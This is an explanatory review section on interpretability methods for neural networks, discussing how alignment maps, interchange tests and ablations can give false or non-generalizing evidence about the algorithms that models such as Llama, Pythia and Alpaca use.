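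This shows that linear maps can distinguish two algorithms when a network stores its variables linearly. Training guaranteed this here by assigning each variable to fixed neurons, but in ordinary networks it is an assumption that isn't always safe. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found nonlinear representations in recurrent networks, and numbers arranged along a helix in language models. Linear maps can still find some of these representations. Days of the week arranged in a circle, for example, lie in a plane, which a linear map can pick out. But a researcher who allows only linear maps can't use their success or failure to find out whether networks store variables linearly. Linear maps can also produce false fits, as Sutter and colleagues show in their 2026 paper.

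A less rigid approach is to allow any map but penalize complexity. Interpretability researchers have debated the same issue for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property itself, whatever the network does with it. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it, but they never agreed on one of these. For alignment maps, a complexity penalty would easily rule out the map in the proof, which needs a separate entry for every mixture of inputs. It is much less clear how much to penalize a one-layer nonlinear map. In the Pythia experiments, maps with one or two layers reach a perfect IIA only late in training, so they do seem to depend on something the model has learned. Nobody has a principled way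 to say whether 100% with such a map is better evidence than 90% with a linear one.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy removes the need to choose a penalty for the map's complexity. If the same kind of map fits both copies equally well, the fit is no evidence about what training produced. By this standard, the linear map's score on the trained Pythia model is some evidence, but the eight-layer map's perfect score is not. I expect most published claims based on linear maps to survive the comparison, but few of the strong claims based on nonlinear maps.

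The comparison can also miss errors. A trained network has many directions that separate its inputs and many that steer its outputs, while an untrained one has fewer useful directions of either kind. A map could therefore join two unrelated directions that exist only after training, and the control would not detect this.

The remaining proposal is to test the map on inputs it wasn't fitted to. The map in the proof is a lookup table, which has no entry for a new input. In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues did score their maps on held-out examples, and the maps passed, even on untrained networks. But the held-out Pythia sentences were new combinations of names that had appeared in training. In a further experiment, they fitted the map on one set of names and scored it on a completely different set.

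On the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even complex maps then gave no alignment. The earlier 100% evidently depended on the map having learned those particular names. On the fully trained model, the nonlinear map still had a perfect IIA and the linear map a reasonably high one. The paper's main text reports the failure without separating the two models, so it reads as if the trained model had failed too.

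Holding out names thus distinguished a trained model from a random one even with a powerful map, which holding out sentences could not do. How much this shows about the algorithm is less certain. The researchers ran this split with only one algorithm, and a wrong algorithm might also have generalized to new names in the trained model, since that model has learned to treat names alike.

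## When interchange tests pass and ablation finds nothing

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, gets about 99% of two-digit sums right. Someone adding 27 and 64 on paper adds 7 and 4, writes down 1, and carries 1 to the tens column. If the model also has a variable for the carry, then swapping in its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues (2026) found a place in the model's activations where this swap works. They then deleted that part of the activations, and the model still added almost as well.

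The interchange test suggests that the model carries the one at that location, while the ablation suggests that the model doesn't need the location. Either the swap works by a route the model never uses, or the ablation missed a variable the model uses. The circuit M\* has the first problem by design, and the Llama result raises the question of whether trained networks have it too.

### How a map joins two unrelated directions

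Sutter and colleagues treat a feature as a node in a causal graph, with an input side (what sets its value) and an output side (what its value changes). An alignment map can match the two sides to different directions in the activations. A discriminative direction separates two classes of input, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. Moving the activations far enough along a steering direction reliably changes the output. A parasite feature arises when the map uses a difference along the discriminative direction to push the activations along the steering direction, although the network handles the two independently.

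The paper doesn't formally define "independently" because that is hard to do inside a network. It gives two signs that should usually be enough. The directions may track unrelated properties of the data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number, or moving along the discriminative direction may not change the steering threshold.

The thought experiment with the added gender neuron, which nothing in the network reads, shows how a map can join the two directions. Suppose that the neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, that another coordinate in the same layer is −2 for singular subjects and +2 for plural ones, and that the model writes "is" when this coordinate is below −1 and "are" when it is above 1. A researcher now proposes the absurd algorithm that women take plural verbs, and tests it with a linear map:

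1. The base is "The man next to the counter", with −1 on the neuron and −2 on the number coordinate. The source is "The woman next to the counter", with +1 and −2.
2. The map reads the difference along the neuron, which is 2.
3. It multiplies the difference by a gain, here 2, and adds the result to the number coordinate, which goes from −2 to +2.
4. The model writes "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts.

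Steps 2 and 3 happen in a single swap of one coordinate, because an invertible linear map can read along one direction and write along another. The gain has to be large enough for every swap between a man and a woman to cross the threshold. It also has to be small enough that a swap between two women, whose readings may differ a little, doesn't. The paper's theorem guarantees a suitable linear map under three conditions:

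1. There is a steering direction with some threshold $t$.
2. There is a discriminative direction along which the two classes lie beyond $+d$ and $-d$.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and there is room for a gain that is neither too small nor too large:

$$\frac{m + t}{2d} < \frac{g}{w}$$

Here $m$ is the largest distance of any activation along the steering direction, $g$ is the smallest distance from any activation to the threshold, and $w$ is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction. The left side is the gain above which a swap between classes always crosses the threshold, and the right side is the gain below which a swap within a class never does. In the example, the left side is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5, and the gain has no upper limit because the neuron has the same value for every woman.

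The proof has a gap that matters for the absurd algorithm. It counts a swap within a class as a success if the output stays the same, but the unchanged output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer. Llama does this on addition, but a model that writes "is" after "the woman" does not, so for that model the map reproduces only the effect of swapping one gender for the other.

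Rotations are safer because they read and write along the same direction and cannot amplify. In the example, the paper's rotation would move the number coordinate by only 1, to −1, which is not enough. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the classes to lie much farther apart, so the neuron would have to read beyond ±3.

### Making gender choose the verb

For the first experiment, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia-1b without adding any neuron. They trained a map that rotates the whole activation and then applies a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. They then swapped one of those two. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 other pairs. All the sentences had singular subjects.

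Swapping gender with the richer map strongly changed the odds of a plural verb across layers, and did so more consistently than swapping it with a rotation alone. Two other models show that the extra freedom isn't always necessary. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best rotation shifted the odds about 8-fold and the best richer map about 17-fold. In GPT2-medium, the best rotation shifted them about 12-fold, slightly more than the best richer map. The researchers don't know whether the rotations there had found parasites.

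Nobody would propose that a competent English model picks verbs by gender, so the result won't mislead anyone. It is a useful control because it shows how well this kind of map can fit an algorithm that is almost certainly false. Ablation could not have added much, since the model doesn't perform the task.

A sentiment task gave a similar result. Llama reads a sentence such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and rates its sentiment. Under one map, the topic (food or entertainment) controlled the rating, and swapping topics made the target rating about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. This happened even though the test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, so holding out words does not filter out parasites, although it did separate trained networks from random ones in the earlier experiment with names.

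### Carrying the one

The carry variable is more worrying because researchers had taken it seriously. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing interpretability methods, includes it as a plausible variable, but rotations had failed to find it in Llama there. Sutter and colleagues trained their richer map on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others. The map worked best in layer 20.

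They then deleted the two-dimensional plane that contained the supposed variable, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting ten random planes at the same layer gave an average of 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13. The plane may play some minor part, since deleting it lowered accuracy slightly more than deleting random planes did. But a model that relied on it for the carry would have lost far more. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that never carried would get a large share of the sums wrong.

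As a second check, the researchers moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed two clusters on one diagonal, and both clusters sat in a region where moving a prompt into it left the answer unchanged. The regions where the move raised or lowered the answer by 10 lay on the other diagonal.

This explains how the swap succeeds. If the clusters are near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), exchanging the first coordinate moves a prompt to (−1, −1) or (1, 1), where no real prompts lie and the answer shifts by 10. Exchanging both coordinates would move it to the other cluster without changing its answer. For real subject-verb agreement in Pythia, by contrast, singular prompts were in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts were in the region that produces plural verbs.

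The paper relies partly on the right angle between the two directions, but the angle is weak evidence because the linear part of the map can stretch the plane and change angles. Checking whether each cluster lies inside its matching output region seems the better test, because stretching doesn't affect the result.

The researchers also trained maps to make the carry add or subtract other numbers. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible theory of addition has a carry that adds 7 to the answer. This is probably the strongest evidence against the carry variable, and it doesn't depend on ablation.

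The paper cautions that language models can compensate for parts that researchers remove, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the plane. It adds that finding a parasite at one location doesn't show that the model lacks a carry variable, which it might store in a nonlinear form.

### The earlier dispute over illusions

Three years before the parasite paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described a narrower version of the problem. The illusion in that paper also combines two directions. One varies between inputs but has no effect downstream. The other is dormant, meaning it stays about the same on real inputs but would change the output if moved. A parasite's steering direction can instead be one that the network uses all the time.

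The toy network copies a number. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 times the second plus the third. The first value is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose the input is 1, and the hidden state's component along the direction that weights the first two values equally is replaced with the component for input 5. Both values rise by 2, so the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Swapping the third value, the one the network really uses, would give the same output.

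Ablation detects this only if it removes the right thing. Removing only the mixed direction pushes the second value to −0.5 and lowers the output from 1 to 0, as if the direction mattered. Removing the first two values entirely leaves the output at 1. With M\*, ablation in the translated coordinates likewise agreed with the swap, and only removing D1 itself showed that the circuit never used D1.

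The researchers looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the task in which the model should predict that Juana gets the mango. Earlier work had concluded that attention heads pass along which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Distributed alignment search (DAS) nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that seemed to hold the name's position. For comparison, the researchers also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model ends up preferring the wrong name.

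| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Fitted direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the entire layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. Three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activations are disconnected, so many such combinations are possible. After the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, there was a direction with an even stronger effect.

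They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that cancel out, which the swap separates. They think this is unlikely because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". Their first argument is that the test for illusions also rejects the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. The direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising the third value and lowering the second by half as much leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, swapping 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Nothing keeps real activations out of directions that the next layer ignores, so some overlap is normal.

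Wu and colleagues' second argument is that the effect in GPT-2 is too small to count as a finding. Swapping activations along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had also reported illusions in factual recall, where a swap makes a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but they had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

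The first objection does seem to defeat the test that removes the disconnected part, at least as a general rule. It doesn't apply to the whole-layer swap, which never divides a direction into parts. That swap assumes that the MLP is a natural unit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, since rotating the toy network's hidden values makes the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one. The second objection was fair in 2024, when no example combined a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on many new inputs with an ablation that had no effect. The carry variable is such an example, although it needed a slightly richer map than a rotation.

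### States that the network never visits

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, broadened the dispute by asking whether a swap produces activations that the network could have reached on its own. Swaps often produce activations that it could not. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. For every shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates, some swaps land outside the shape. The researchers also measured a shift in the activations produced by three common methods, including a version of DAS.

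Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless for many claims if the change doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. The paper gives a small network in which inputs of class A switch on either the first or the second of three units, and inputs of class B switch on none. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network classify both kinds of B input as A. One kind is classified as A through the first unit, as a real A input can be. The other is classified as A through the third unit, which no natural input switches on, but a count of successes would include both.

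According to Grant and colleagues, whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support. They can reduce the shift without lowering IIA by penalizing it while training the map. In a synthetic task, maps with smaller shifts also worked better on new classes. But the penalty also applies to harmless shifts, and they don't offer a general way to tell these from harmful ones.

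*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off shows which swaps depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successful swaps went through pathways that pushed single units outside their normal range. On subject-verb agreement, few of the successful swaps in GPT-2 used the pathways, but between 47% and 76% did in Qwen2.5-7B.

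Measuring how far swapped states lie from natural ones did not reveal the problem. On the pronoun task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway were typically closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Holding later units within their normal ranges and checking how much of the answer remained worked better, but it failed for most of the pathways built so that every unit stays in range and only the combination is abnormal. A parasite feature whose steering direction the network regularly uses could well be in that group.

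In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes from standard methods depended on units outside their normal range. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that such cases are uncommon in practice, though the check would have missed nearly all cases where the units stayed within their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the few successes DAS had on agreement looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from the most important directions at the final word position.

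### When the ablation result should win

The claim that a swap at this location changes Llama's answer by 10 is only about control. The swap is sufficient evidence for it, even if the network doesn't normally use the variable, and ablation has no bearing on it. Ablation matters for the further claim that the network gets its own answers through the variable.

A network can use a variable that passes an interchange test even though ablating one copy of it doesn't change the answer. For example, a network might store a yes/no variable as two copies, each +1 or −1, add them with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and answer by the sign of the total. When the value is +1, swapping the first copy to −1 gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, which flips the answer. Setting that copy to zero leaves 0.4, so the answer stays the same. Ablation only removes the first copy's contribution, while the swap replaces it with an opposite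 one that outweighs the second copy.

Measuring the total instead of the accuracy would reveal the copy, because removal cuts the total from 1.0 to 0.4. The carry result gives only accuracy after ablation, so it can't rule out a second copy on its own. Later components that compensate for what was removed can hide a variable in much the same way.

Swapping the whole region that contains the fitted direction is often more informative. The region receives a state that real inputs produce, and other components have nothing missing to replace. In the two-copy network, swapping everything at the first location still flips the answer. In the copying network, swapping the first two values together does nothing, and in GPT-2 swapping the whole MLP doesn't help either. In Llama, moving a prompt to the other cluster leaves its answer unchanged.

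The choice of region is a weak point. If the region is the entire state at some layer, the swap will nearly always work, whatever the fitted direction was doing. If a parasite uses a direction that the network uses for another purpose, ablating the region will cause damage that looks like confirmation. In the thought experiment with the extra neuron, deleting the plane would also delete the number coordinate, so the model would get plural verbs wrong.

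A null ablation should overrule a high IIA when three further results support the null: the network's confidence in the right answer barely changes, swapping the whole region fails, and the same kind of map fits an absurd algorithm equally well. The last check takes little compute, since training the carry map for one layer took 95 minutes on one graphics processor. If the whole-region swap works and the maps to absurd algorithms fail, a null ablation more likely means that the network has a backup mechanism.

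The carry variable in Llama does badly by this standard, although nobody has reported how the ablation affected the model's confidence. The plane in layer 20 is very unlikely to be the main place where the model stores its carry. Neither test shows whether the model stores one somewhere else.

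## When an algorithm fits the tested inputs and fails on new ones

Every test of the carry variable in Llama used two-digit sums. People who look for such a variable usually hope to learn something about inputs they haven't tried, such as longer sums or sums written in words. A report that an algorithm fits but fails out of distribution could mean that any of three things did not generalize: the network's accuracy, the alignment map, or the algorithm's predictions of what the network does.

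### Accuracy, alignment and prediction

In the earlier example of the network that judges whether a price lies between two bounds, a researcher uses prices in dollars to find an alignment map for two variables, one for each comparison. The researcher then switches the prices to lira.

If the network's accuracy falls on new inputs, that is only weak evidence that it no longer runs the algorithm. For example, if the bounds are 8 and 12 and the network reads 10,50 as 1050, it can compare that number with both bounds correctly and still give the wrong answer.

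The alignment map may fail on lira prices, so that swapping the same coordinates no longer changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The network may still answer correctly if it stores the comparisons elsewhere for these prices or computes the answer another way. If a new map fitted to lira prices works, the algorithm applies to more inputs than the first map did.

Finally, the algorithm's predictions may stop matching the network's behavior, including its mistakes. An algorithm that solves the task perfectly never predicts a mistake, so its prediction is wrong whenever the network makes one. "Drop the comma, then compare" is a worse way to judge prices than "compare", but it describes the network above better. That description could remain exactly right even if the network's accuracy on lira prices collapsed.

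Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, separated the first two failures in an experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small language model. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with letters as labels and found coordinates that held the position of the right option. They then changed the labels and swapped those coordinates between questions without refitting anything. With lowercase letters, every swap worked. With digits, the model still answered 95.0% of questions correctly, but a digit question used as the base followed the swap only 45–49% of the time. When a digit question was the source, the swap moved a letter question to the predicted position on 92–96% of pairs. So the model writes the position to the same place under both kinds of label, but with digits it doesn't rely on that place alone, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

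In their second experiment, Muratore and Mathis used a model that answered about 80% of school science questions correctly. They trained one map to make the model's output on the base question match the source question's correct answer, and another to make it match the model's own probabilities for the source question, right or wrong. On the 111 test pairs where the model got the source question wrong, swaps with the second map transferred the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the first. The first map scored slightly higher (71.5 against 70.0) on the usual benchmark, which uses only questions the model gets right. A map can therefore have a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on that benchmark and still be worse at reproducing the network's errors.

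### Two inputs that hide the wrong variable

An algorithm can pass every interchange test and still read the wrong input. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. A hidden unit h copies x1, and the output copies h. Nothing uses x2. Suppose that the only inputs anyone considers are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that a researcher proposes this algorithm:

$$V = x_2, \qquad \text{output} = V$$

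The researcher aligns V with h and runs the swaps. With the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 1), the algorithm sets V to 1 and predicts 1. In the network, h becomes 1 and the output is 1. The other three pairs also match, so the IIA is 100%. The correct algorithm, with V = x1, also scores 100%. No swap among these inputs can distinguish the two algorithms.

Adding the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) separates the two algorithms. After a swap, the network outputs the source's x1, while the wrong algorithm predicts the source's x2. These values are equal for half of the sources, so the wrong algorithm matches the network on 8 of the 16 pairs. The correct algorithm still matches on all 16.

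Restricting the wrong algorithm to inputs where x1 equals x2 makes its predictions about outputs true. The explanation is still wrong, because anyone who used it to decide which input to change would change x2 and see no effect. Such restrictions are often sensible, though, because many useful explanations hold only for typical inputs, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a procedure for finding the inputs on which a proposed algorithm holds.

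Ablation gives the right answer here even on the original two inputs. Fixing x2 at 0 leaves both outputs correct, and fixing x1 at 0 leaves only one correct. Ablation succeeds because fixing x2 at 0 when x1 is 1 is the same as running the network on (1, 0), which is not one of the original inputs.

Testing more inputs can't rule out every such failure. Suppose the network has a third input z, which was 0 in every test so far, and outputs the opposite of x1 whenever z is 1. The earlier results stay the same, but the algorithm V = x1 now fails on half of the possible inputs. Testing z = 1 would reveal this, but the network could have another exception that depends on a fourth input. For any algorithm and any finite set of tests, there is a network that passes every test and departs from the algorithm on the next input. A claim about new inputs therefore needs an assumption about the network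 as well as test results, for example that it has no special rule for the untested inputs.

Researchers outside interpretability have studied when such assumptions are justified. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points to the theory of transportability, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to determine when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another, and notes that interpretability researchers have mostly not adopted it. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, gives a more practical rule, which is to choose new inputs that keep the proposed mechanism intact but break the competing shortcuts. In the puzzle these inputs are (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the rule works only if someone has already thought of the shortcut.

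Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could succeed with a counting rule (there are as many closing as opening parentheses) or a nesting rule (no parenthesis closes before its partner opens). Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all 270 networks got at least 99% right on similar held-out strings. The researchers then tested strings such as "))((", which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. One group of networks followed the counting rule, another followed the nesting rule, and a small third group answered according to the first symbol alone. The third group could not have used that shortcut on the training strings, because it misclassifies half of the strings that break the rules. Even a correct account of how these networks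 classified familiar strings would therefore have been wrong about the new ones.

Ablation results also depended on the inputs. Li and colleagues forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly, which lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. Across networks, the effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. One kind of head was common in networks that followed the nesting rule, but removing its attention pattern made those networks follow the rule more often. A quarter of the heads that showed this pattern on familiar strings attended to the opposite positions on new ones.

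Yet the presence of such heads on familiar strings predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule. A pattern can evidently be a reliable sign of a rule without helping to carry it out, and an ablation can have no effect on familiar inputs even when the part it removes matters on other inputs. These networks are tiny, the two candidate rules are known, and the prediction depends on comparing many networks trained on the same task, which is rarely possible with a large language model.

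### Price comparison in Alpaca

The price task comes from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, an early attempt to use distributed alignment search (DAS) on a general-purpose language model. They asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to say yes only if an item's price fell between two dollar amounts. It was right 85% of the time. They limited the task to amounts 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because the model made errors outside that range. Their version of DAS also learns how many coordinates to swap.

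The comparison covers four algorithms that all solve the task. The baseline in the table is the score with a random rotation instead of the fitted one.

| Proposed variable | Best IIA | Baseline, about |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.6 |
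| The pair of bounds as a single value | 0.72 | 0.6 |

The two algorithms that check bounds clearly fit better. To see whether the fit depended on the particular prompts, Wu and colleagues trained a new map with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 dollars and tested it with 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the training bounds and 0.95 on the new ones. It was 0.83 both with irrelevant text in front of the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With the "True" or "False" answers, the map worked less well in the last few layers, where the model presumably turns its decision into a particular word.

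The same checks exposed a false fit to a LLaMA model with random weights. The search reached an IIA of up to 69%, barely above the 66% a constant answer would get, and IIA fell to 0% on all the changed prompts. Sutter and colleagues' test with separate sets of names detected false fits to an untrained model in much the same way.

These results are good evidence that the map carries over to new inputs, but Alpaca handled those inputs just as well as the originals. Its accuracy was 94% and 95% for the two pairs of bounds, and 84% with the irrelevant text and with the new answer words. Only one test used examples that the model got wrong. On 1,000 of these, the IIA for the two-bound algorithm was still 0.71, and the researchers suggest that the model was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer. They may be right, but the score is fairly weak evidence that the algorithm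 describes what Alpaca does when it errs, because 0.71 is the best score over many layers and positions, and the rejected algorithms did about as well on ordinary inputs.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang and colleagues studied the task two years later with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and looked for prompts that did hurt accuracy. Replacing dollars with lira lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, and typos lowered it to 80%. Neither change affects how to solve the task, so a model that applied a systematic solution to every prompt should have been unaffected. The researchers asked whether the variables found on ordinary prompts could predict which answers to the new prompts were wrong.

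They did this for five tasks, changing the prompts of each in two ways. They took the algorithms from earlier research, and researchers only partly understand the mechanism for the last three tasks. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after each change.

| Task | Variable | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a price is within bounds | Result of each comparison | Lira instead of dollars (96% to 91%) | Typos (96% to 80%) |
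| Indirect object identification | Position of a name | Chinese names (98% to 83%) | Reworded question (98% to 71%) |
| Name the country of a city | Country | Prompt in another language (90% to 86%) | Examples all from one country (90% to 78%) |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the right option | "Alfa, Bravo" instead of "A, B" (65% to 60%) | An extra option claiming that A is right (65% to 55%) |
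| Follow an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97% to 96%) | Reworded question (97% to 92%) |

Their main method is counterfactual simulation. It rests on the idea that if a variable really produced the network's answer to a new input, its value should produce matching answers when the researcher moves it elsewhere:

1. Use DAS on ordinary inputs that the model gets right, to find the location L of the variable V.
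2. Run the model on the new input x and save the activations at L.
3. Insert them into k ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and count how often it gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

In the notation used earlier for IIA, the score is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow x}(b_i) = A_{V \leftarrow x}(b_i)\,\big]$$

where the $b_i$ are the ordinary inputs. This is the IIA formula with the new input as the source every time. Averaging over many bases cancels out whatever else in a particular base affects the answer. The algorithm needs a value of V for the new input, and the method can infer it from the model's own answer, so nobody has to know whether that answer is right. A second version of the score uses the probabilities of the first few output words instead of a count.

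For example, suppose the model rejects a price in lira, apparently because it is too high. The researcher takes the activations for the upper-bound comparison from that question and inserts them into dollar questions that the model would otherwise answer with yes. If the model now says no to nearly all of them, it probably used the comparison to reach its original answer, and the method rates that answer as likely to be correct. If the model keeps saying yes, its original answer came from something other than the comparison.

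This method can detect answers that bypass the algorithm, but not answers that the algorithm produces from misread inputs. For example, a network that reads 10,50 as 1050 and then compares it correctly will store a clean "too high" that carries over to every base input. If the expected answers come from the model's own output, the method gives this mistake a high score. The algorithm also only roughly describes Llama, which seems to skip the upper bound when the price is already below the lower one.

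Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two common kinds of predictor. The first is confidence scores, which use the probability that the model gives its own output. The second is a probe that they trained on the activations at the last word of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones, without regard to what those activations do.

They measured each predictor by its AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

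On ordinary price prompts, the probe predicted better than counterfactual simulation, with an AUC-ROC of 0.955 against 0.907. With lira prices, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. On indirect object identification with Chinese names, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, the best confidence score 0.767 and the probe 0.607. When the question was reworded, the probe scored 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was best on 8 of the 10 changed prompts, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. One exception was the longer Harry Potter passages, where a confidence score did better (0.931 against 0.860).

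The country task shows the pattern most clearly because the researchers could increase the shift in steps. They gave the model two worked examples from a single country, then asked about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy was 89% and one of the confidence scores had an AUC-ROC of 0.90. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72% and the same confidence score had an AUC-ROC of 0.69. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.93 in both cases.

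The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the predictors may look more useful as warnings than they are. The model gets about 9 out of 100 lira questions wrong. A predictor that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would flag about 25 of those 100 answers, only 7 of them wrong. AUC-ROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on how rare the mistakes are.

A high IIA also doesn't guarantee that a representation predicts the model's correctness well. In distribution, IIA and predictive performance rose together across locations and settings, but the link disappeared near an IIA of 1. Some representations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted correctness on new inputs poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these easily whether or not it answers correctly. Among locations with similar IIA, they recommend choosing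 the one that predicts correctness better. This partly addresses Geiger and colleagues' worry that a variable found by a supervised search such as DAS might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it.

### Tests of the same idea on code and circuits

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, November 2026) applied these methods to a harder problem. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct. Their verdicts were only somewhat better than chance, with 57–74% accuracy when correct and incorrect programs count equally. The researchers used DAS to find six coordinates that control the verdict, then tested whether those coordinates could show when to trust it, both on programs in a different language from the one used for fitting and on problems from a different benchmark.

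For Qwen, an ordinary probe's AUC-ROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed, while the two methods based on the causal coordinates fell only to 0.73. A probe on those coordinates beat the best other method by 0.042 ± 0.021 on average. For gpt-oss, every trained method lost between 0.07 and 0.12, and the causal ones were not significantly better than the rest. Changing the benchmark from algorithmic puzzles to practical programming tasks lowered scores more, and all the trained methods for Qwen then scored below 0.5.

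The warning about high IIA also applies to gpt-oss. In three of the tested layers, swapping the coordinates produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time, but a probe on those coordinates scored only 0.52–0.58 on programs in a new language, no better than probes on random coordinates. In two earlier layers, the IIA was only 0.54–0.64, but the probe did better (0.56–0.68). This is probably because the later coordinates hold the final yes or no, which looks the same whether the reasons behind it were good or bad. But Qwen's layers with an IIA of 0.95 remained informative, so a high IIA doesn't always mean that the coordinates are uninformative. Campos and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use IIA to distinguish the two cases.

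The advantage for Qwen was also limited, because most of it came from identifying problems on which the model was generally a poor judge. In comparisons of verdicts on different programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62, which is not much help to a user choosing among several candidate programs.

Some apparent failures to generalize are failures to fit the original inputs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used the same version of DAS as the Alpaca study to look for a carry variable in four-digit problems, in two versions of a model with different post-training. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the exact predicted answer once in one version and eight times in the other. The search scored only 3.1% and 9.4% even on the pairs used to choose the maps. Because it never found a carry variable, the held-out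 scores are not evidence that one existed on some inputs and vanished on others.

Circuits often fail to carry over to new versions of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made several variants of each task that kept the rule for the answer but changed surface features, such as the number of people in a story. It found a circuit for each variant and tested whether that circuit remained faithful on the others. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit was faithful on the other. One reason may be that wording affects which components a model uses. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the circuits that GPT-2 small used for subject-verb agreement fell into two distinct groups according to the sentence template, so a circuit averaged over both groups might not describe either one.

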